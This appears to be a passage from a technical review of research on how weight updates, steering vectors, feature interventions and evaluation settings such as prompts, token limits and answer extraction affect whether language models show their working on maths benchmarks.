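Lin and colleagues infer from the pattern of scores that the receiving model must be capable enough, and that the two models should be "linearly connected", meaning that the models on a straight line between their two sets of weights are not much worse. These conditions are hard to separate here, because checkpoints 4 and 5 are close together and are also much better at maths than the others. Closeness in training steps is not enough, since checkpoint 3 gained nothing from checkpoint 4's update despite being only 6,000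 steps earlier.

The direction of transfer also seems to matter. In six of the ten pairs, the earlier checkpoint's update helped the later one, and in all six it helped more than the reverse transfer did. This may be because later checkpoints inherit what an earlier update builds on, while a later update may depend on things the earlier checkpoint had not yet learned. But the later models were also more capable, which could produce the same pattern.

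In another test, Lin and colleagues added the weight updates from OLMo 2's released tuned models to earlier checkpoints. Checkpoint 3's score on IFEval, which tests whether replies obey instructions that a program can check, rose from 15.7% to 68.3%, close to the finished Instruct model's 75.6%. Its GSM8K score rose only from 24.4% to 40.2%, compared with 85.3% for the finished model. A barely trained checkpoint gained almost nothing on either test.

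A weight update can give a model most of an assistant's ability to follow instructions but much less of its skill at maths. Showing working might transfer with either the instruction-following or the maths skill. The results in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* suggest that long replies, at least, are easy to produce this way.

The MATH-500 prompts in the checkpoint experiment contained no worked examples, which leaves more room for a change in format. Applying the update from checkpoint 4 raised checkpoint 5's score from 16.6% to 34.2%. But the test still called for worked answers, so the result doesn't measure unrequested working either.

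### From ordinary models to diffusion models

Qin and colleagues tried a harder transfer, from Qwen2.5-7B, which writes from left to right, to Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in blank positions. Dream's developers had started from Qwen2.5-7B's weights and trained them further to generate this way. Qin and colleagues added the difference in weights between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its base model to the Dream base model, with λ = 0.9, a value they chose using IFEval. They also tried the reverse, adding Dream's own tuning update to the Qwen base model.

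| | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B base | 66.5% | 20.8% |
| Dream-7B base with the Qwen update | 81.7% | 40.2% |
| Dream-7B Instruct | 83.0% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 62.5% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base with the Dream update | 56.0% | 16.2% |

The first transfer's success is surprising because converting Qwen into Dream had moved the weights about 32 times as far as Qwen's instruction tuning did. The Qwen and Dream tuning updates also point in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.013 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation).

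Qin and colleagues attribute the failure of the reverse transfer to ancestry. Dream inherited much of the structure that Qwen's update acts on, but Dream's update may rely on features that appeared during the conversion and that Qwen never had. Transfer between the OLMo checkpoints also works better from ancestor to descendant than in reverse.

Small updates to a model's behaviour can transfer between models with shared ancestry, but wholesale changes to the model apparently can't. Qwen2.5-Math is a version of Qwen2.5 with much more pre-training on maths, and the difference between their weights is 82 times as large as the instruction-tuning update. When Qin and colleagues added all of that difference to Dream, its GSM8K score fell to zero. Adding even a twentieth of it lowered the score slightly.

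The reverse transfer raised Qwen's IFEval score from 40.5% to 46.7% but lowered its maths performance. The maths may have got worse because Dream's update made Qwen answer more briefly, or because it damaged the steps themselves. Counting the answers that show working would help to decide between these explanations, but Qin and colleagues report only scores.

The GSM8K prompt also asked for reasoning, but in as few steps as possible, because replies had often used up their 256 tokens before reaching an answer. So the 15-point gain on GSM8K can't measure how often models show their working unasked, and little of it probably came from models switching from bare numbers to written steps.

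Even the size of that gain is uncertain. The Dream base model scored 66.5% in the main comparison but 76.6% in the test with the Qwen2.5-Math update. For the smaller Nemotron model, changing only the prompt raised the base model's GSM8K score from 59.1% to 78.0%. With the transferred update, the model scored 88.1%, a gain of 29 points over the base model's score with the first prompt and 10 over its score with the second. The second prompt matched the one used for the updated model.

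To compare the two kinds of model fairly, Qin and colleagues tuned Qwen and Dream on the same 100,000 maths problems with worked solutions. Adding Qwen's weight update to Dream recovered much of the improvement that Dream got from its own tuning. The paper's hints about format concern only length, as tuning made the replies longer and the token limits had to be raised.

The other hint comes from the larger Nemotron model, which wrote long, reasoning-like replies even with its thinking mode off. When Qin and colleagues replaced part of its own tuning update with part of Ministral's, the replies became much shorter, but its MATH-500 score barely changed, from 89.2% to 89.0%. Transferred weights can evidently change reply length a great deal with little effect on the score, although shorter replies may still contain steps.

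### An edit that replaced "Let's think step by step"

In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) asked a frontier model to edit the weights of a much smaller one. They counted the answers that showed working, at least after the edit. Most of their experiments used tasks such as giving a word's opposite, but one used GSM8K and the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B.

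The editing model had a Python session with the small model loaded, 16 GSM8K problems with worked solutions, and the exact prompt format for the test. The prompt put the problem after the label "Input:" and ended with "Output:", with no examples and no request for steps. The editing model could read and overwrite any weight and run the small model up to 50 times. A filter rejected code that computed gradients or ran an ordinary training loop. The instructions did not mention reasoning or phrases that encourage it.

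OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made three of the edits and Google's Gemini 4 Argon made the fourth. Skianis and Likas tested each edit on 200 other GSM8K problems.

| | Astra, run 1 | Astra, run 2 | Astra, run 3 | Gemini | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, bare prompt | 41.0% | 41.0% | 40.0% | 41.0% | 40.8% |
| Unedited, with "Let's think step by step" | 60.0% | 57.0% | 59.0% | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| Unedited, with 16 worked solutions | 70.0% | 67.5% | 62.0% | 70.0% | 67.4% |
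| Edited, bare prompt | 64.0% | 57.0% | 58.5% | 57.0% | 59.1% |
| Edited, with "Let's think step by step" | 59.0% | 58.0% | 57.0% | 59.5% | 58.4% |
| Edited replies that showed reasoning | 98.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |

All four edits raised accuracy on the bare prompt by at least 16 points. When the prompt asked for steps, the edited models did no better than the unedited one (58.4% against 59.0%). This suggests that the edits made the model write steps more often without making the steps more accurate. Each score comes from only 200 problems, so the comparison could have missed an improvement of a few points.

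Counting the replies that show reasoning matters because an edit can raise a maths score in other ways, such as by stopping a model from repeating itself until it runs out of tokens. Almost every reply from the edited model showed reasoning, and the gain matched the gain from using the phrase with the unedited model.

Skianis and Likas give no matching count for the unedited model. They say only that it "often reasons unprompted", and they don't define what counts as reasoning. The scores allow a rough estimate. If the unedited model's worked answers were right 59% of the time, like the edited model's, and its direct answers were right between 5% and 25% of the time, then about 46% to 66% of its replies were worked answers. The edits made an existing behaviour more common and, on these assumptions, raised *s* from roughly a half or two thirds to almost 1.

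With sixteen worked solutions in the prompt, the unedited model scored 67.4%, about 8 points more than the edits achieved. The examples probably did more than get the model to write steps. They may also have shown it a good way to set them out.

### What the editors changed

The four edits reached almost the same result by different routes. In its first two runs, GPT-6 Astra changed one matrix in a middle layer, in the part of the layer that processes each token separately. The change was "rank-one", which means that two lists of numbers, *u* and *v*, determine all of it:

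new matrix = old matrix + *u* × *v*ᵀ

The list *v* determines when the change takes effect, and the list *u* determines what it adds to the model's internal state. The change altered 13.8 million weights, but the two lists together contain only about 10,000 numbers.

In the first run, editing the weights shifted the model's internal state at the end of the prompt in almost the same direction as adding "Let's think step by step" did, with a cosine similarity of 0.95. The second run's shift was less similar, at 0.52, but all of its replies showed reasoning too. Researchers can also produce similar shifts by adding a vector to the internal state while the model runs, a method called steering.

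In its third run, GPT-6 Astra rewrote the model's internal representations of two tokens in the prompt's labels, changing only 3,069 weights. The prompt's text stayed the same, but the labels now affected the model differently.

Gemini 4 Argon built a detector in the final layer that adds a fixed vector whenever it recognises the prompt's format. Every reply then showed reasoning. The final layer's output at one position affects later tokens only through the token that the program picks. If the detector fired only at the end of the prompt, as in the design that the editors often used for other tasks, it could have directly changed only the first token of the reply. That would fit Wang and Zhou's finding that a base model's worked answers often follow a less likely first token.

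None of the edits did much damage to the model's other abilities. The edited versions predicted ordinary text about as well as the original, and they scored between 74% and 78% on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, compared with the original's 77%.

### How far this counts as "no training"

No one trained the small model in this experiment, but the editor had seen 16 worked solutions, so the result doesn't show that working can appear when the data contain none. The editor also knew that the test would score only the final number, and it could try edits on its 16 problems before choosing one. Selecting edits this way is much like rewarding correct answers, which favours showing working whenever worked answers are right more often than direct ones.

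A stricter test would give the editor the same problems with only the final answers. If *s* still rose, the cause would have to be the editor's own knowledge or its search for a higher score, since it would have no steps to imitate. A second test would make random changes of the same size to the same weights. The base model already showed its working often, so any change that made direct openings less likely might also raise *s*. Skianis and Likas report no random edits for GSM8K.

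The new habit may also depend on the exact wording of the prompt. Skianis and Likas did not test the GSM8K edits with other wordings, but they did test edits for the word and number tasks, using a smaller Qwen model. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra's edits scored 92.6% with the original labels and 12.8% when "Q:" and "A:" replaced them. When GPT-6 Astra was given the four test wordings in advance, including "Q:" and "A:", accuracy with those labels was 84.7%. However, accuracy averaged 20.9% on five other wordings that it had not been given. If the GSM8K edits are equally narrow, changing the labels would return the model to its old mixture of direct and worked answers.

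## What changes inside the model when it begins to show its working?

The change can be very small and act only at the start of a reply. In several models, adjusting the internal state once, at the first token, turns most bare answers into longer, more accurate ones. But most of these experiments used models that had already been instruction-tuned, or compared base models with models trained to write very long reasoning. They are therefore better evidence of what ordinary instruction tuning could change than of what it does change.

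### How one word can change the whole reply

A small shift in the probabilities of the first token can change a model's whole reply. Suppose a model is asked how many pens there are in 3 boxes of 6. In this invented example, it gives "18" a probability of 0.48 as the first token and "First" a probability of 0.42. Greedy decoding picks "18" and the reply ends there. An update then multiplies the odds of "First" against "18" by 1.5, which moves each probability by nine percentage points, to 0.51 for "First" and 0.39 for "18". The reply now opens with "First", and the most natural continuation is a step of working.

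The same thing can happen across a test set. Suppose the log odds of "First" against the bare answer ("18", for example) are spread evenly between −1 and 0.2. They are above zero for a sixth of the problems, so *s*, the share of worked answers, is 0.17. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 adds 0.4 to each log odds value, which puts half of them above zero. *s* therefore triples to 0.5, even though the model is no better at multiplication.

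A small change in the weights is enough to make a model show its working. A model scores each possible token by multiplying its internal state, a list of thousands of numbers, by a matching list for that token and adding up the products. Suppose the state has 4,096 numbers and an update shifts each one just enough to add 0.0001 to the gap between the scores for "First", which begins a worked solution, and "18", which gives only the answer. The gap grows by 0.41, and the reply changes format. The direction of the update matters far more than its size. If the shifts were the same size but had random signs, they would mostly cancel out and typically move the gap by only about 0.006.

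### Ending the prompt with "To"

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze the weights of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used reinforcement learning to train a steering vector, which they added to the internal state in one layer. With the vector in the last layer, the average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 14.3% to 29.4%, about half the gain from training the whole model. No later layer processes the result, so this vector can only change how likely each token is. Its largest effect was to make "To" more likely as the first token.

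Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised the base model's score by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the favoured word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

Sinii and colleagues measured the model's scores but not how much working its answers showed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B probably writes steps for most problems anyway, so the opening word may have led to better working rather than more of it. Vectors in other layers affected more than the opening word. The one in the second-to-last layer raised the score further, partly by favouring words such as "calculations" over "solution".

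Instruction tuning seems to preserve much of the base model's relevant structure. When Sinii and colleagues trained vectors for every layer of a base model and moved them to its Instruct version, they got 55% to 94% of the gain that the Instruct version's own vectors produced. Moving vectors the other way gave 28% to 38%. Weight updates also tend to transfer better from ancestor to descendant than the reverse.

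### Steering a few features at the first token

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, looked for the internal signal that starts a worked answer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers call the entries in this list features and hope that each represents something recognisable.

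The researchers ran 1,000 GSM8K training problems with two prompts, one asking for the answer without explanation and the other for a step-by-step solution. They compared the features at the first generated token, picked those that differed most, and tested the effect of increasing each one. For the final test, they increased one feature in each Llama model, five in each Qwen model and ten in each Gemma model, but only at the first token.

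The table gives GSM8K accuracy, with the average reply length in tokens in brackets.

| | Asked for the answer alone | Same prompt, with steering | Asked for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
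| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

Steering raised accuracy by at least 25 points in every model, even though the models were still prompted not to explain. The Qwen models did about as well with steering as when asked for steps, but their scores in the last column are probably too low, since many of those replies seem to have hit a limit of about 512 tokens. He and colleagues didn't count worked answers, but *s* almost certainly rose, given the longer replies and higher scores.

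The effect fits the first-token account well. In an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the most likely first tokens without steering included "$", "16" and "12", while the most likely with steering was "Let". Most of the gain disappeared when He and colleagues steered the single Llama feature after the first token instead.

The other controls are harder to interpret. One added the average difference between the internal states for the two prompts, without selecting particular features. This worked almost as well in the smaller Llama model (68.4%), but had no effect in Qwen3-4B and little in the smaller Gemma model. Selecting features clearly helped in some models but was hardly necessary in Llama.

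They also suppressed 25 of the features throughout Qwen3-4B's replies while asking it for steps. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, but the replies got slightly longer. If the features only selected a format, the replies should have become short. Either the features also support the calculation, or suppressing them damages the model more generally. Suppressing 25 unrelated features would help to show which explanation is right.

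Asking for steps may not usually work through the feature that He and colleagues steered. Across 200 GSM8K problems, the feature's average peak activation early in the smaller Llama model's replies was 0.10 when the prompt asked for steps and 0.01 when it asked for the answer alone. Peak activation had a correlation of only 0.14 with the type of prompt, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Steering the feature strongly can evidently start a worked answer, but an ordinary prompt probably relies mostly on something else.

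There is also a dispute about whether such features represent reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected features that were more active on reasoning text than on other text, across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them or paraphrased reasoning text so that it no longer did, so no feature passed every test.

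He and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. When they told the model to restate the problem using words such as "First" and "Therefore" but not to calculate anything, their feature was even less active than when they asked for the answer alone, so it doesn't simply detect those words. The dispute matters less for answer format, because a feature that only makes "Let" a likely first word could still turn direct answers into worked ones.

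### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, studied the difference between a base model and a reasoning model, which they call a "thinking" model. They tried to reproduce it with a small set of steering vectors and a rule for when to apply each one.

A very small sparse autoencoder, trained on sentences from the thinking model's reasoning, sorted them into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. A vector trained for each type then pushed the base model towards the thinking model's next token where the two models disagreed.

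The combined system writes with the base model while the thinking model reads along. If both would choose the same next token, the system uses it. If they disagree, the autoencoder identifies the type of reasoning from the thinking model's internal state, and the system adds the matching vector to the base model. Venhoff and colleagues measured success as

recovery = (combined score − base score) / (thinking score − base score)

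Three of their thinking models grew out of the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them the fairest comparison:

| Thinking model | Further training | Base, combined and thinking scores on GSM8K | Recovery on GSM8K | Recovery on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 69.5%, 95.5%, 97.2% | 94% | 60% |
| R1-Distill | Imitation of another model's reasoning | 69.4%, 78.4%, 97.6% | 32% | 15% |
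| QwQ | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 69.7%, 77.9%, 97.9% | 29% | 14% |

Over three maths test sets, average recovery was 76% for the four models trained only by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for models trained by imitation, but that figure matches their results only if QwQ is included. The four models trained by imitation alone average about 8%. Small models and easy problems raise the 76% average considerably. For the two largest models trained by reinforcement learning, recovery on the two harder test sets was 49% to 60%.

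Venhoff and colleagues think the two kinds of training teach different things. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own replies, so it mostly teaches the model when to use what it can already do. Imitation trains a model on someone else's text, which may contain kinds of reasoning the model has never produced. They acknowledge another possible explanation, that their method is bad at finding vectors for the changes imitation makes.

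Other comparisons suggest that reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitation training does. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found almost no change in the next-token probabilities at more than 98% of positions after one form of reinforcement learning, and at more than 83% after a less restricted form. *The Imitation Game* (2026) looked at the tokens a model chose after imitation training. The base model ranked 78.9% of them first and 5.5% below third. In a 250-token reply, 5.5% is about 14 tokens, which is enough to change how the reply develops.

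The random controls support the claim that both the trained vectors and the choice of reasoning type matter. When random directions replaced the trained vectors, the combined system did worse than the base model. With the right vectors but the wrong types of reasoning, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. However, the thinking model selected the type of reasoning at every steered token, so the base model never had to make that choice.

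The experiment provides little evidence about how a model goes from giving only answers to showing its working, because Qwen2.5-32B already solved almost 70% of the GSM8K problems and was probably writing steps for most of them.

### Letting a stronger model choose some of the tokens

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, replaced tokens instead of steering the internal state. Qwen3-0.6B-Base wrote the reply, and Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode took over for one token wherever the two models disagreed strongly. They measured disagreement at each position as

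disagreement = −Σ P_base(t) × ln P_strong(t)

The sum, over the whole vocabulary, is high when the base model favours tokens that the stronger model considers unlikely.

Disagreement between the two models was highest near the start of the reply, most often about 5% of the way through. Words that plan or redirect the solution made up 1.9% of the base model's classified tokens but a third of the replacements. Shen and colleagues also found that disagreement was high where the base model was uncertain. Their formula for disagreement partly guarantees this, because it adds the base model's uncertainty to the divergence between the two models.

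| | GSM8K | Average of six maths sets | Average pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 29.9% | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| With about 4% of tokens replaced | 56.5% | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| With about 13% of tokens replaced | 80.4% | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, thinking | 81.6% | 43.4% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 97.8% | 78.1% | 87.3% |

Replacing about 8% of the base model's tokens brought it level with the small thinking model on pass@8, which allows eight attempts at each problem. Replacing 4% closed 91% of the gap on pass@8, but only about 53% of the gap in single-attempt accuracy.

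One of their examples shows a change in format. Asked for the total number of goals in a football match, the base model began with a boxed answer of 10, then wrote two solutions with different answers and got stuck repeating itself. With replacements, the reply opened with "Okay, let's try to figure out", later checked an unclear sentence in the problem, and reached the correct answer, 16.

A good opening didn't produce most of the gain, though. When the stronger model wrote the first quarter of the reply, average accuracy was 25.7%, lower than when 4% of the tokens were replaced at points of disagreement. Replacing a quarter of the tokens at random gave 26.4%. The opening may determine whether a reply contains steps, but later tokens also affect whether those steps lead to the right answer.

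A larger base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, already scored 75.4% on GSM8K, so it was almost certainly writing out its steps. Replacing about 6% of its tokens lowered that score to 72.0% but raised accuracy on the harder test sets. This suggests that replacing a few tokens helps little on easy problems once a model is showing its working.

These comparisons all involve models trained for long reasoning, but *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) has some evidence on ordinary instruct models. As a reply gets longer, a base model and its instruct version differ on fewer of the next tokens. A base model given the start of a tuned model's worked answer will therefore probably continue in much the same way. This fits the idea that instruction tuning changes the format mainly by changing how a reply begins.

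### How much behaviour a weight change buys

Researchers can also compare how far training moves the weights with how much it changes the model's predictions. In *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026), leverage measures the change in predictions against that from random changes of the same size:

leverage = divergence caused by the update / average divergence caused by random updates of the same size

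The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between next-token probabilities, calculated for a very small step in each direction and averaged over about 51,000 tokens of web pages, chats, maths and code. A leverage of 1 means an update changes predictions no more than a random one would.

| Training stage | Size of update, relative to the weights | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Late stretches of pre-training | 37–38% | 0.8–0.95 |
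| Supervised instruction tuning | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| Preference training | about 0.01–0.1% | 378–22,570 |

These figures come from released models, mainly from the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families. Much of preference training's large apparent advantage in efficiency over instruction tuning comes from differences in how far training moved the weights. In Shiromani's own runs with a small Qwen model, leverage usually fell as the weights moved further. When both kinds of training had moved them by 0.1%, preference training had only two to four times the leverage of instruction tuning.

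An update with high leverage can still have a small total effect. The total grows roughly with leverage times the square of the update's size, which gives 5.5 × 0.15² ≈ 0.12 for instruction tuning and about 0.001 for one preference-trained model with a leverage of 1,452 and an update of 0.085%. Instruction tuning may therefore have changed predictions about a hundred times as much. This estimate is very rough, because the approximation is poor for large updates and random changes don't affect every model equally.

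Leverage measures how much an update changes the model's predictions, not its reasoning or the format of its replies. The first token of a reply is only one of thousands of positions in the average, so an update could turn every bare answer into a worked one and barely affect leverage. An update that changed the tone of every sentence could have high leverage and leave *s* unchanged.

### Does a small intervention show that the ability was already there?

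A tiny change that brings out reasoning shows that the model could already reason, provided the change could not carry much information about the problem. "To" is the same for every problem and contains no maths, so any correct steps that follow it must come from the model. The same is true of a fixed push to one feature.

The argument is weaker for Venhoff and colleagues' combined system. Choosing one of 15 vectors carries up to about 4 bits of information, and the thinking model made that choice at dozens of points in a long reply and also decided when to intervene. The argument is weaker still for Shen and colleagues' replacements, because one token from a typical vocabulary can carry 16 to 18 bits, enough to supply a missing number or even the answer. The stronger model was also about 13 times larger, and with enough help the base model beat the thinking model of its own size on average,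 so some of that ability must have come from outside the base model.

Training a small number of weights may still teach a model something new, rather than bring out an ability it already had. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, added a rank-one change to each of the main matrices in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and trained these changes on 1,000 worked examples from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They got 73% to 90% of the improvement that training every weight gives, while training under 0.03% as many numbers. But 0.03% of 32 billion is almost 10 million, which leaves plenty of room for new content. The model had also already been instruction-tuned and scored 83.4% on MATH-500, so the experiment is about how a model learns to reason at greater length, rather than how it starts to show its working.

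Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a more direct test, which measures how much usable information a model absorbs from its training data:

information absorbed = Σ (bits needed to predict each answer before training on it − average bits per new answer after training)

Suppose a model needs 9, 5 and 3 bits to predict its first three training answers, and 2 bits for every later answer, including new ones. The bits it has absorbed are those above 2 per answer, or 7 + 3 + 1 = 11, and such a small total suggests that training brought out something already present. If it needed an average of 3 extra bits on each of 1,000 answers, it would have absorbed 3,000 bits, which looks more like learning something new. Donoway and colleagues expect learning a format to appear as a brief early burst, separate from the slower gain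 in ability. They also warn that scores alone can't distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one, since the score may start at zero in both cases. The number of training examples can't replace the count of bits, because a single example can remove a lot of uncertainty about a rule.

Even when the inference holds, it applies only to the model tested. All six models that He and colleagues tested had been instruction-tuned, so steering may have brought out something that the tuning put there. A direct test would use an instruct model to generate only the first token of each reply and its base model to generate the rest, with the same plain-text prompt for both. If *s* then matched the instruct model's, the first token would account for the change in format. Any remaining gap in accuracy would have to come from the effect of instruction tuning on the rest of the reply.

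## How much of a change in score comes from how answers are prompted, cut off and marked?

A different prompt, token limit or marking program can move a maths score by tens of points while the model's weights stay the same. An update that changes the format of a model's replies can interact with any of these settings, so the model's score may rise or fall even if its working is no better or worse. In one case, switching off a model's thinking mode produced a gain 93% as large as the gain from editing its weights.

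### From prompt to mark

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on the cafeteria problem before and after instruction tuning. A program builds the prompt, perhaps with a chat template and some solved examples. The model writes until it produces a stop token, writes a stop phrase chosen by the evaluator (such as "Question:"), or reaches the token limit. Another program then searches the reply for an answer and compares it with the correct one.

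In this invented case, the untuned model copies the style of the examples and writes "23 − 20 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9." The program reads the number after "The answer is" and marks it correct. The tuned model restates the problem and works through it in numbered steps. With a limit of 50 tokens, its reply may be cut off before it reaches the 9. With a higher limit, it may write that the cafeteria has 9 apples, then add that 3 of them were left over from lunch. The program can't find "The answer is", so it takes the last number, 3, and marks the reply wrong.

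A rough formula separates these failures from mistakes in the maths:

score ≈ (share of replies with a finished, readable answer) × (accuracy of those replies)

If 95% of the untuned model's replies have a readable answer and 60% of those are right, it scores 57%. If tuning raises the accuracy of readable answers to 80% but leaves only half of the replies readable, the score falls to 40%. Conversely, a base model that often runs on past its answer will score higher after any update that makes it stop there, whether or not it gets better at maths.

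### Prompts that hold a model back

An unsuitable prompt can make a base model look weak, which makes later training look more effective than it was. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 18 points lower on MATH-500 with the chat template that Liu and colleagues tested than with the bare question. If researchers used that template before and after reinforcement learning, training that only taught the model to handle the template could appear to add those 18 points. An unsuitable prompt for the base model also inflated one of the gains that Qin and colleagues reported from transferred updates. A fairer baseline is the base model's score with whichever of several prompts works best on a separate set of problems.

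The test setup can also lower tuned models' scores. Shiromani tested 21 pairs of released models, each a starting model and a version with further training. The MATH-500 prompt was plain text with four solved examples and no chat template. In ten of the pairs, the further-trained model scored lower than its starting model. The largest drop was in a version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's long reasoning. It scored 8%, compared with 49% for the starting model, but only 10% of its replies reached a boxed answer within the 768-token limit. About four fifths of the answers that the marking program could read were therefore correct.

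With a plain-text prompt, Qwen2.5-7B scored 49% before post-training and 45% after. When Shiromani multiplied the post-training update by 1.5, the score rose to 68%. The larger update is unlikely to have added 23 points of mathematical skill, so the prompt had probably kept the instruct model from using some of the skill it already had.

Solved examples affect both the format and the accuracy of answers. In tests by Ariel and colleagues, five examples with bare answers cut the average long-answer share, *w*, from 43.7% to 4.0% on GSM8K. The examples also lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when the prompt asked for the answer alone, but raised it by 2.9 points when the researchers forced a direct answer.

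In the forced condition, the examples could only affect direct answers, which they slightly improved. In the requested condition, they also stopped most of the working that models had been adding unasked. If the examples improved direct answers equally in both conditions, losing that working lowered scores by about 8.5 points. In 181 of 406 pairs of models, the model that benefited more from the examples in one condition benefited less in the other, which is not far from what chance would give.

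The wording of the request for a final answer can have effects of this size on scores as well as on *w*. Ariel and colleagues tried four wordings on GSM8K. Requested answers beat forced ones by an average of 7 points with one wording and 18 with another. Accuracy on forced answers stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under these four wordings and two others, so nearly all of the change came from replies that left room for steps.

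### Replies that run out of tokens

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* shows how a token limit can make a useful update look destructive. The experiment added most of the real post-training update for Qwen3-0.6B to its base model, then tested the result on GSM8K with the base model's prompt, which contained eight solved examples. Replies were limited to 256 tokens.

| | Score | Replies that hit the limit | Accuracy of finished replies |
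|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.5% | 5% | 63% |
| Base model with the real update | 19.9% | 59% | 42% |
| Base model with a random update | 4.1–5.8% | 29–59% | 7–8% |

The random updates were a control to show what happens when the weights change by the same amount at random. Each matrix received random changes of the same overall size as its real update, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared changes. One of the three versions also matched how unevenly the real update spreads across directions, but the directions were random.

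The model with the real update hit the limit about as often as the one with the first random update, so the share of unfinished replies can't distinguish a useful change from a harmful one. The difference shows in the finished replies, of which 42% were right with the real update and at most 8% with a random one. Length counts can also mislead, because the random updates made many more replies run on to the limit. This would raise *w* even though the models had lost most of their ability to solve the problems.

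The token limit may account for about 22 points of the 40-point drop. This estimate assumes that the unfinished replies would have been right as often as the finished ones, in which case a high enough limit would have brought the score to about 42%. The true share may be smaller, because the replies that finished were probably to easier problems. The rest of the drop could come from the unfamiliar prompt or from the incomplete update, which left out the changes to the vectors that represent tokens. The complete instruct model, which has nearly the same weights, scored 64.5% with its own chat template and a 512-token limit, compared with 20% in this experiment.

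Models trained for long reasoning are even more sensitive to the token limit. Ariel and colleagues tested eight models on MATH-500. With thinking mode on, the models averaged 85.5% with a limit of 30,720 tokens and 51.7% with a limit of 3,072. With thinking mode off and a prompt that asked for steps, they averaged 90.2% under the shorter limit. An evaluator who used only the shorter limit would conclude that thinking mode lowered scores by nearly 40 points. Even with the longer limit, the models that scored worse in thinking mode were mostly those with many unfinished replies.

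The share of replies with a readable answer can also help explain why a score changed. *Rank Measures* reports that shrinking the whole post-training update of Qwen3-0.6B to about three quarters of its size raised the GSM8K score from 62.3% to 65.8%. The share of replies with a boxed answer fell slightly, from 97.4% to 96.4%, so the gain can't have come from more replies reaching an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same kind of edit raised the share of unfinished replies from 3.5% to 8.7%, and accuracy fell by 3 points. At an accuracy of about 26%, the extra unfinished replies would explain 1 to 2 of those points.

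### Finding the answer in the reply

A model can reach the right answer within the limit and still get no credit. Shiromani also multiplied the post-training update of SmolLM2-1.7B by 1.5 to see whether the gains from training would remain.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24% | 5% |
| Instruct model | 45% | 19% |
| Base model with 1.5 times the update | 4% | 15% |

The model lost its whole gain on GSM8K but kept 71% of its gain on MATH-500. Answers were extracted differently on the two tests. On GSM8K, the program took the number after "The answer is", the phrase used in the solved examples, or the last number in the reply if the phrase was missing. The phrase appeared in 182 of 200 replies from the instruct model and in 20 of 200 replies with the larger update. On MATH-500, the program took the contents of the last box in the reply.

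The larger update also affected where replies ended. The evaluator stopped the model on MATH-500 when it began a new example with "Problem:", and the share of replies that ended this way fell from 22% to about 1%. A model that keeps writing after its answer will often add more numbers, so a program that takes the last number will pick the wrong one. A boxed answer can still be extracted as long as the model doesn't write another box. Shiromani found that the GSM8K replies still contained correct reasoning, but didn't mark them again with a better rule, so we don't know how much of the 41-point drop came from extraction. With twice the update, the MATH-500 score fell to 1% as well.

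Stopping rules can cut answers short. For forced answers on GSM8K, Ariel and colleagues stopped the model at the first closing brace, which ends the box. They couldn't do this on MATH-500, because the usual notation for a fraction has braces around its top and bottom, so the rule would have cut the answer 14/3 after the 14.

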